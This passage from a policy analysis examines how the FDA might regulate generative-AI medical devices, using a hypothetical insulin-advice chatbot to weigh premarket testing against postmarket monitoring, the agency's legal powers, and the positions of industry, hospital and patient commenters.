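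The FDA could go further and refuse to authorize higher-risk devices unless the maker can show that it controls when the model changes. The agency would not need power over the supplier, because the maker's control over the model affects whether the device will stay safe after the review. For the insulin chatbot, the maker might need a pinned model version, a guaranteed period of availability and a tested replacement. Some companies would be unable to get those terms from suppliers of the most capable models and would have to use a model they can run themselves.

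## Can monitoring after sale make up for less evidence before it?

Suppose the insulin chatbot has completed 300 test conversations without a harmful error. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. The maker could keep testing, or it could start selling and pay clinicians to check what the chatbot tells real patients. In Question 18 of the discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it might sometimes be appropriate "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if monitoring after sale is stronger. Covington reads this as a sign that the FDA is open to moving some of the checking to after sale. Innolitics advises companies that answer only one of the 26 questions to choose this one.

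### What would each kind of monitoring find?

Crowell & Moring says a maker could monitor its device by repeating its benchmarks on a schedule, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift, which is a decline in performance after the patients, the data or the underlying model change. In Question 20, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work.

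Repeating the benchmarks can show that the chatbot has become worse at something the maker already tests, but it adds little about anything the tests left out. If the original benchmark had no patients with kidney disease, whose bodies clear insulin more slowly, next year's run will have none either, and the chatbot will pass again. The maker could add such patients, but only after learning about the problem some other way.

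Detecting drift takes little work because nobody has to grade an answer. Yoo and Bailey explain in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that the systems supplying a device's inputs can change over time and affect its performance in ways users may not notice. For example, an update to a glucose sensor might raise every overnight reading by 5%, and the chatbot might then recommend too much insulin. Software that compares this month's readings with last month's could detect the shift within days.

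But drift detection only finds changes. If the chatbot has mishandled kidney disease since its first day on sale, drift detection will miss it. That is a serious limitation for Question 18, because the FDA would be accepting uncertainty about how well the device works when it goes on sale.

Clinician review is better suited to that problem because it covers real conversations, including those with confused or argumentative users. However, clinicians can read only a small share of them. Suppose patients have 50,000 conversations a week with the chatbot and clinicians read 200, chosen at random. At six minutes each, that takes 20 hours a week. The clinicians read 1 conversation in 250, so on average they will find 1 of every 250 harmful errors. If the chatbot makes a harmful error in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, there will be 50 a week, and the clinicians will find one about every five weeks.

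They may also be unable to tell from a transcript what happened to the patient next. The insulin chatbot's maker could check the patient's later glucose readings. The maker of a symptom checker has no equivalent, because a patient the checker wrongly reassures may end up in a hospital with no connection to the company.

A supervisory agent could read every conversation and send the suspicious ones to clinicians. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful errors and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations. Each week it would flag 45 harmful errors and about 1,000 harmless conversations. Although about 96% of the flags would be false, clinicians who spent their 200 reviews on a random selection of them would find eight or nine harmful errors a week instead of one every five weeks.

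The clinicians would still need to read some conversations that the agent had not flagged. An agent built on a similar language model might consistently miss the chatbot's mistakes, and the flagged conversations would not reveal this. Innolitics proposed in 2024 that engineers and radiologists audit its AI grader against acceptance rates above 95%, with a second model checking the first. A grader that met this target could still miss rare errors.

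### The case for the trade, and the risk to early patients

Innolitics, a consultancy, makes the strongest case for accepting less evidence before sale, which it has argued for since the FDA's advisory committee meeting in November 2024. A premarket study covers one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch. The company has to pay for the study before it has any revenue, which Innolitics warns can bankrupt it. Monitoring continues as the model and the patients change, and it can find failures nobody thought to test for. Innolitics therefore thinks that replacing some premarket evidence with monitoring would save companies time and money while giving the FDA more evidence overall.

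Much of this is right, especially for rare errors, which testing before sale will probably miss. But if the chatbot makes a harmful error in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, clinicians who read 200 random conversations a week would take almost ten years, on average, to see one. The supervisory agent would flag one about every two weeks, among some 2,000 false alarms, and clinicians would need about 100 hours a week to check all the alarms. So monitoring can find rare errors that a study would miss, but only if the maker reviews far more than a small sample of conversations or if patients recognize the harm and report it.

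Relying on monitoring after sale in place of testing before it looks much worse for common errors. Suppose the chatbot makes a harmful error in 1 of every 200 conversations. It has a 22% chance of getting through 300 test conversations without one, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 3,000. If it goes on sale after the smaller test, clinicians who read 200 conversations a week have an 87% chance of finding a harmful error within two weeks. By then the chatbot will have made about 500 of them. In the larger test, it would have made about 15, and no patient would have acted on any of them.

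Grading those 3,000 test conversations would take about 300 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a company planning to sell insulin advice, though the company would also have to make the conversations realistic. The FDA seems to have little reason to let a company skip a test that could find common errors with so little effort.

Some of the risk comes from how quickly the product spreads. If the maker allowed only 1,000 conversations a week at first and clinicians still read 200, they would have the same chance of finding a problem within two weeks, but about 10 harmful errors would have occurred instead of 500. Limiting early use would make it much safer to accept less evidence before sale, as would a rule for when the maker must stop. The TEMPO pilot already has some limits of this kind.

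Innolitics also argues that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. This weakens its case because, if so, the FDA would be giving up premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring that those manufacturers would have done regardless. The FDA might still gain the right to see the results, which matters because a company has less reason to look for problems once it has started selling. Innolitics says the clinicians who review the sampled conversations would be independent, which would make problems less likely to be missed.

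Lenz points out that CDRH's guidance on weighing benefits and risks in PMA and De Novo reviews already allows authorization when questions about effectiveness remain and postmarket data may answer them. In her firm's experience, CDRH has been reluctant to authorize devices on this basis. That is a practitioner's impression, not a count of decisions, but it gives some reason to doubt that CDRH will suddenly embrace the approach. She adds that if CDRH does accept it for generative devices, it might do the same for other types.

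Reluctance is reasonable because removing a device is harder than refusing to authorize it. A 510(k) clearance does not expire. The FDA can order a recall if there is a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, but a device that turns out to be merely ineffective might not meet that test. Companies may also resist bad results once patients and hospitals depend on the product.

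### Could the FDA compel a company to monitor continuously?

For monitoring after sale to make up for less evidence before it, the FDA would need the power to enforce that monitoring. Lenz thinks the agency's ideas for monitoring, unlike those for testing before sale, may require new legal authority. Arnold & Porter says whether legislation is needed remains an open question. The question matters most for the 510(k), the route for over 96% of AI-enabled devices according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

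The FDA has several powers over devices already on sale, but none of them amounts to a general power to require continuous monitoring:

| Existing power | Could it compel continuous monitoring of a 510(k) device? |
|---|---|
| Adverse event reporting | No |
| Quality system rules | Partly; makers must collect data after sale but have wide discretion over how |
| Special controls | Yes, if the FDA writes monitoring into the controls for that device type |
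| PMA conditions | No, because they apply only to PMA devices |
| Section 522 orders | For some devices, and usually for a limited time |

#### Adverse event reports

A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to either if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, and patients can report problems voluntarily.

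The system depends on someone connecting the harm with the device. A patient who wakes up with dangerously low blood sugar might blame a small dinner and never mention the chatbot. The American Hospital Association (AHA) also complains that the reporting tool has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for risks specific to AI. It suggests adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between the training data and the patients who use the device. Those fields would make reports more informative, but errors that nobody noticed would still go unreported.

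#### Quality system rules

The Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR) goes further by requiring manufacturers to gather feedback after production, investigate complaints, analyze the data and correct the causes of problems. An FDA inspector could reasonably ask the chatbot's maker why it had never looked at a real conversation. But the regulation does not specify how many conversations the maker must review or how often.

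Updating the QMSR to deal with drift, as Lenz suggests, might lead to a legal dispute. Congress authorized the FDA to write quality system rules about manufacturing practices and the validation of a design before production, but specified that this validation does not include evaluating a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA could present scheduled technical tests as quality control, but a company would have a better argument against a rule requiring permanent clinical review of its product.

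#### Special controls and PMA conditions

Special controls, which by statute can include postmarket surveillance, are the most promising route for new types of device. If the insulin chatbot went through De Novo, the FDA could require its maker to review a set share of conversations each month and report the results. The maker of any later chatbot that used it as a predicate would have to do the same.

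A company can avoid a duty to monitor by finding an existing device type with lighter controls. UpDoc's app belongs to a type without detailed special controls, so a competitor that used it as a predicate would not inherit such a duty. To add one, the FDA would normally have to change the rules for the whole type, after giving companies notice and a chance to comment.

For a PMA device, the FDA can make continuing evaluation and regular reports a condition of approval, and it can withdraw approval if the company doesn't comply. These powers are close to what the FDA would need for the approach raised in Question 18. But a company hoping to do less work before sale is unlikely to choose a PMA.

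#### Section 522 orders

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order surveillance of a class II or III device if its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It also covers other devices, including those that children are expected to use a lot and certain implants. The FDA can issue the order when it clears a device or at any time afterwards.

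The insulin chatbot would probably qualify, but a tool that recommends hydrocortisone for poison ivy probably would not. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan, and the FDA could insist that the plan include regular reviews of conversations.

The timetable suits a hip implant, which changes little after sale, better than a chatbot. The manufacturer has up to 15 months to start the surveillance, and by then it may have replaced the language model more than once. The FDA can generally order no more than 36 months of surveillance unless the manufacturer agrees to a longer period or the two go through a dispute process. The agency could use such an order to investigate a known concern, but the order would be a poor way to monitor a product throughout its life.

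#### Is a new law necessary?

In 1997 Congress told the FDA to consider whether controls after sale could reduce the effectiveness data it needs for a PMA, and whether they could speed up 510(k) reviews. Neither provision removes the basic tests for authorization. A promise of later data does not show that a 510(k) device is substantially equivalent to its predicate. The PMA provision also concerns effectiveness, while the main uncertainty about an insulin chatbot is whether it is safe.

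Lenz's caution therefore seems right for a rule covering every generative device, but the FDA could do a lot without Congress. It could require monitoring in the special controls for each new device type and use section 522 where the potential harm is serious. It can also issue regulations requiring device makers to keep records and make reports that help assure safety and effectiveness. The FDA might be able to base a broad monitoring rule on that power, though the rule would probably take years and companies could challenge it in court.

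A predetermined change control plan could also include monitoring, but companies choose whether to request one. The FDA would have the most trouble requiring hospitals to monitor. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but that duty is much narrower than running a monitoring program for the manufacturer.

### What the FDA heard when it asked about monitoring in 2025

The FDA had already asked for practical advice on monitoring on 30 September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The request covered all AI-enabled devices, including generative ones. The FDA wanted to know which measures, tools and data sources people used and what led them to reassess a device. It observed that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behavior in changing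 conditions, according to Law's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025).

The questions suggest that the FDA did not know clearly how well companies monitor their AI devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommended monitoring plans, which could count as a risk control in a premarket submission. But one commenter, quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, objected that the draft "encourages, but does not require" monitoring and does not clearly outline mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits. If monitoring is optional and companies don't share the results, the FDA has little basis for judging whether monitoring could replace some premarket evidence.

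#### Device makers want to use the existing rules

The September request drew more than 100 comments, MedTech Dive reported. AdvaMed told the FDA to rely on existing requirements, including the QMSR, which it said provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance. It warned that duplicative or prescriptive requirements could undermine safety and innovation. AdvaMed had taken a similar position in January, when it argued that the agency's premarket and postmarket powers were already sufficient for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

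AdvaMed's concern about duplication is reasonable, since the QMSR already requires companies to collect and act on data. Its position is harder to reconcile with the trade in Question 18. If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale, it needs to know exactly what evidence it will get afterwards, and a rule that leaves most choices to the manufacturer cannot guarantee that. Companies that want lighter premarket requirements will probably have to accept more prescriptive monitoring than AdvaMed would like.

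The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted special monitoring only in special circumstances. It said that locked models may carry less risk and need no monitoring after sale, unlike models that keep learning. That distinction would have exempted every AI device the FDA had authorized by 2024, all of which were locked. Locked models can also have errors from the start. For example, a locked insulin chatbot that mishandles kidney disease will keep doing so until someone notices.

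#### Hospitals want manufacturers to do the work

Hospitals and medical groups agreed that AI devices need monitoring but thought manufacturers should do it. The AHA wanted vendor standards that set performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and requirements to keep users informed. Depending on the device's classification, a manufacturer might revalidate it periodically or monitor it continuously. The American College of Surgeons also supported making vendors responsible for monitoring, rather than surgeons or other clinicians.

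The AHA represents hospitals, which would otherwise bear the cost, but its concern about capacity is serious. It says that rural hospitals and others with few resources may lack the staff to oversee AI tools, and that many have not deployed any as a result. Reviewing 200 conversations a week for each of ten products would take 200 hours a week, the work of about five full-time clinicians, whom few small hospitals could spare. If the FDA let products onto the market with less evidence and expected hospitals to find the remaining problems, those hospitals might have to either use a device without adequate checks or not use it at all.

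But manufacturers could not do all the monitoring alone. A company whose software drafts radiology reports may never learn that a shadow the software dismissed was cancer, because the diagnosis is in the hospital's records. Hospitals would have to share some patient outcomes, with privacy protections, even if the manufacturer paid for the analysis. The FDA is asking how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and standards bodies, according to Arnold & Porter.

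The AHA also suggested that companies could get more uses of the same technology cleared through fewer 510(k)s in exchange for submitting detailed monitoring plans, with additional special controls. This might reduce paperwork without reducing the evidence for each use, which makes it less risky than the broader idea in Question 18. The AHA would not extend monitoring standards to decision-support tools that fall outside the device definition.

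#### Patients notice different failures

Patients who responded to the request wanted monitoring they could see. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient rights group, wrote that patients experience an AI device's failures as extra visits, extra tests, confusion or distress. Few of these would count as serious injuries, so the current reporting system would mostly miss them. A chatbot that sends too many people to the emergency department could cause these problems and still look safe in the adverse event data.

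Dan Noyes, a health care AI strategist with a chronic condition, asked that patients be told how AI contributes to decisions about their care and when a company updates the model. He wrote that for patients, approval "is not the finish line — it is the starting line". If the FDA accepts more uncertainty at approval, there is a strong case for telling the first patients that the evidence is thinner than usual, what the company is still trying to find out, and how to report a bad answer.

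## Do commenters want the existing pathways adapted or replaced?

The main trade groups want the FDA to keep its existing pathways, though they disagree about how much the agency should change within them. The docket received more than 500 comments, RAPS reports, about five times as many as the FDA's 2025 request about monitoring. The number of comments doesn't decide the outcome, and the agency doesn't have to answer every significant point, as it would have to for a proposed regulation.

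Some groups gave their views in 2024 and 2025, before the FDA suggested competency tests or a risk grid. Those statements are good evidence of what a group wants in general, but weaker evidence of what it thinks of the August 2026 ideas.

Almost every group asks for "risk-based" oversight, so readers can't infer much about a group's position from the phrase. The AMA uses it, as does ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, in a letter of 19 October listed by Targeted News Service. The current system already sorts devices by risk, so a group can use the phrase without asking for any change. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, uses it to argue against new requirements for all AI devices, while radiologists use it to ask for extra controls on the riskier ones.

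### Keeping the pathways and clarifying them

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the FDA that a device's class, predicate and pathway "remain governed by established statutory and regulatory principles". Its reasons are largely economic. It warned that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment or cause the United States to lose its lead in medical AI. These problems would mostly come from rules that are too strict. The Chamber does not include harm to patients from unsafe devices among them, though elsewhere in its letter it says patient safety should be central to the rules.

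Its main request on testing is that the FDA write evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. The agency could do this without a new law, because it already recognizes outside technical standards that companies cite in their submissions. But companies would then help write the tests their own products have to pass. The reasons for using independent graders apply equally to whoever sets the pass mark. Giving hospitals and patient groups real influence over the standards would help.

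#### AdvaMed and the radiologists

AdvaMed's medical imaging division made a similar case for the existing system after the FDA's advisory committee met in November 2024. It wrote that the current framework is "likely sufficiently robust to manage the unique considerations of generative AI". The American College of Radiology (ACR) wrote to the FDA about the same meeting and disagreed. In its comments to the committee's docket, the ACR describes itself as representing more than 40,000 radiologists and related specialists. Al-Faruque reported both positions:

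| Issue | AdvaMed's imaging division | American College of Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before sale | Makers already have to show how they control variable outputs | The traditional approach needs significant adaptation |
| New legal powers | Unnecessary unless the FDA first finds a gap | May be necessary |
| Outside quality programs | Third-party assurance labs could duplicate the FDA's work and lack context | The FDA should use existing programs, including the ACR's own registries |
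| Foundation models | Focus on intended use, not on particular technologies | The FDA should publish draft guidance with tiers based on risk |
| Other requests | Flexible labeling; education for clinicians and legislators | Minimum standards for training data, and mandatory tests on diverse patients |

AdvaMed is right that the FDA can already ask a maker to control variable outputs, but the maker also needs a way to measure them. In August 2026 the FDA said its usual method of testing a representative sample may be impractical. This is arguably the kind of gap AdvaMed wanted the agency to find before acting. Because the gap is in testing methods, AdvaMed could accept new tests and still oppose new legal powers. When the FDA asked about monitoring in 2025, AdvaMed still preferred the existing rules.

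The imaging division's view also reflects the products its members make. A radiologist normally reads an AI-drafted report before anyone acts on it, whereas the insulin chatbot described earlier advises patients directly. A framework could be robust enough for the reporting tool but not for the chatbot.

The ACR has a stake in the outcome, since it runs some of the programs it wants the FDA to use. Its request for validation at each site has a sound reason, because software can do well at one hospital and badly at another with different scanners or patients, but it conflicts with what hospitals say they can manage. If a radiologist spent five minutes checking each of 200 drafted reports, one validation would take about 17 hours. A large academic department could spare that time, but a rural hospital with one part-time radiologist might not. The American Hospital Association warned the FDA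 in 2025 that such hospitals lack the staff to oversee AI.

### New methods first, then perhaps a new law

In November 2025, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) told the FDA that it should first apply its existing rules to generative devices. If those prove too rigid, the FDA should adapt them for AI in general, and only then write anything specific to generative AI. CTA expects some adaptation to be necessary, because rules built for physical devices can force the technology into "static, deterministic molds". It cited the FDA's good machine learning practices, development principles that do not deal with hallucinations or with answers that vary.

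As a fallback, CTA thinks the FDA could look at the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the federal program that certifies medical laboratories, if the agency decides it needs a new mechanism. CLIA concentrates on how a laboratory works. Inspectors check the laboratory's quality controls, an outside program sends it samples to analyze without revealing the correct results, and the laboratory can adjust its methods within its own written procedures.

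Under a version of CLIA for AI, the maker of the insulin chatbot might receive unfamiliar patient conversations several times a year and have to return safe advice. Between tests, the maker could reword its prompts or change its model without filing anything. This would solve much of the problem of handling product changes, and the tests might also reveal an unannounced model update by the supplier.

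But the tests would have to be far larger than those for laboratories. A laboratory typically receives five samples three times a year for each substance that the rules cover. If a chatbot made a harmful error in 1% of conversations, 15 test conversations a year would have only a 14% chance of including at least one. Fifteen samples can reveal a badly calibrated blood sugar test because its errors tend to affect every sample, whereas a chatbot's errors may depend on an unusual phrase or a patient's rare condition.

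In 2017 the FDA chose nine companies, including Apple and Roche, to pilot a related approach, in which it would assess a software maker's general quality and then review the maker's individual products less heavily. In 2022 it concluded that it could not implement the approach under its existing powers and that such a system would need new legislation. CTA's fallback would probably need legislation too.

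#### What model suppliers would disclose

CTA's position on transparency suits the model developers among its members. It wants the FDA to judge transparency from documents that developers already publish about a model's abilities, known limits, recommended uses and example results. It argues that training data are often proprietary and do not guarantee that a model will work for the intended patients.

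CTA is right that test results are better evidence of performance, but the FDA would still have reason to ask whether the training data included the test questions. A supplier could answer that in a confidential master file without publishing its data.

### Who is responsible once a hospital changes the prompt?

Vaidya reported that provider groups want developers held responsible for generative devices, and ATA Action asked for "clear accountability". CTA pointed out that many customers modify the product they use, which makes responsibility harder to assign. Hospitals adjust prompts and templates and add their own reference documents, and it is unclear when such a change goes beyond an ordinary setting and legally makes the hospital a manufacturer.

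Suppose a clinic gives the insulin chatbot a protocol that allows larger dose increases than the maker tested, and a patient then injects too much. The maker could argue that the clinic changed the device, and the clinic could argue that the maker allowed the change. The provider groups' principle would not settle who had to test the chatbot with the clinic's protocol.

CTA asked the FDA to define which kinds of tailoring stay within a device's intended use. The maker could, for example, list the permitted settings in its submission and test the device at their limits. The maker would be responsible for anything within those limits, and a clinic that went beyond them would be responsible for testing. This would fit within the current pathways, though it would make generative products less flexible than hospitals might like.

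CTA also wants the FDA to settle the boundary between its oversight and that of the federal health IT office, which covers some predictive tools inside electronic health records. Otherwise, a company whose model works inside these records may have to meet two agencies' different requirements for the same function.

### A license alongside FDA authorization?

The proposals to license AI like a doctor, which inspired part of the FDA's thinking about tests, are the clearest case for a separate system. Their supporters are mainly academics, but the bodies that license doctors have now joined the debate. On 8 December 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, according to *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous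 clinical AI* (Landi, 2026). Its recommendations would take effect only where state boards adopted them.

The boards have a reasonable claim to be involved, because AI that diagnoses patients on its own does work that a person would need a license to do. But state action could add a second regulatory system without replacing the first. Law360 reported in August that some legal experts feared confusion among regulators.

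Federal law also bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from federal ones, and the Supreme Court has applied that bar more strictly to devices with a PMA than to those with a 510(k). A state board could argue that it was regulating medical practice, as states have long done, rather than the device. If courts agreed, the insulin chatbot's maker might need FDA clearance and then permission in each state that had adopted the rules.

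Sharif Vakili, the chief executive of UpDoc, praised the discussion paper and told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies face either a patchwork of regulations or bad actors followed by reactionary rules. UpDoc already has an FDA clearance, so it would benefit if states left regulation to the FDA.

### Stricter rules don't require a new system

People can seek more protection for patients within the existing system. For example, the presumption of class III that Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen suggested in 2024 would use an existing class and its pathway. Conversely, a new license could be easier to get than a PMA if the exam were undemanding.

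Much of the pressure for stricter oversight concerns what happens after a tool is sold. Kellie Owens, the NYU ethicist, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be" and welcomed the FDA's attention to them. She said academic medical centers such as hers examine AI tools closely, but that it is often unclear who has to make sure a tool keeps working. She thinks vendors should, but said that in her experience "that's not always happening". This is one person's experience at a well-resourced institution, but if the problem occurs there, smaller hospitals are unlikely to be better protected.

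The FDA could address most of her concern through special controls for new device types. It could not use them to meet Generation Patient's request for oversight of companion apps, because those apps may not be devices.

### What an insurer expects

Medmarc, which insures life science and device companies, predicts stricter treatment but doesn't say that it wants it. It takes the discussion paper as a sign that the FDA's expectations for monitoring after sale "may be exceptional", because generative AI is so hard to evaluate before sale. It cites algorithms that keep adjusting and intended uses so broad that they allow more kinds of input than a company can test. It expects the amount of monitoring to depend on the two axes of the FDA's risk grid.

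The prediction is plausible, but continuous adjustment is the weaker of Medmarc's two reasons for it, because even a locked model can receive messages that nobody thought to test.

Medmarc also correctly observes that the FDA leaves open whether full autonomy combined with severe consequences would put a product in class III. Automated insulin delivery shows why the FDA might do so. In 2016 the agency approved the first system that adjusted background insulin automatically. That system was a class III device and went through a PMA. Three years later the FDA used De Novo to create a class II type for software that does much the same job. The software was still autonomous and a large overdose could still kill, but the FDA had learned enough to write special controls. Similarly, an early generative product that doses insulin by itself could plausibly start in class III, with later products in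 class II.

Medmarc suggests that credentialing health care professionals might help control the reliability of generative AI. The suggestion rests on a misreading of the FDA's competency idea, but it has some merit for products that clinicians supervise. A hospital could require radiologists to practice finding planted errors in AI-drafted reports before they use the tool with patients. Credentialing would not help users of the insulin chatbot, because no clinician checks each dose.

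### What the FDA has planned since August

On 20 October 2026, the day after the comment period closed, officials from the FDA and the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, spoke about generative AI at The MedTech Conference in Boston. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that they discussed ongoing work on frameworks "better suited" to these products. That sounds more definite than the August paper, in which the FDA proposed no policy change. But "framework" can mean anything from a new law to a guidance document, and "streamlined" suggests that the officials also want a faster process.

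The US and UK could share test methods more easily than pathways, since the UK has no 510(k). For instance, both regulators could use a common set of test conversations about insulin advice, even if each made its own decision about the product.

The FDA's next formal step will probably be guidance. MedTech Dive reported in September that the agency was working on it, and Reuter's November article on the comments also notes that the agency plans to develop policy. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year ending 30 September 2027. The FDA's A-list contains the documents it intends to publish that year, and its B-list contains those it will publish if it has the resources.

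A priority on AI does not necessarily mean guidance on generative AI, and the list was public more than two weeks before comments were due. Even if the FDA issues a draft within the year, it would normally take comments before issuing a final version.

The choice of guidance favors commenters who want the pathways adapted. Guidance can explain what evidence the FDA expects under current law, but Congress would have to create a federal licensing board or a new premarket pathway. The agency could still ask for that legislation later.

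Companies differ in how much they need the guidance. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that the guidance would be helpful but not critical. Aidoc's breakthrough status already gives it more contact with FDA reviewers than most companies get. Erez Kaminski of Ketryx, which helps device makers use AI for compliance, said some developers are going ahead and others are waiting, depending on their size and how much risk they will accept. A small company without Aidoc's access has more to lose if it misjudges what evidence the FDA will want.

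Makers of mental health products may get an answer from separate FDA guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, which the agency had listed as "under construction" for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services did not say explicitly whether the FDA was also working on a policy for generative AI in mental health. For Limbic, whose best-known study rated the quality of single therapy sessions, the evidence guidance could be the more important of the two, because it might settle whether the company has to show that patients' symptoms improve, and for how long.
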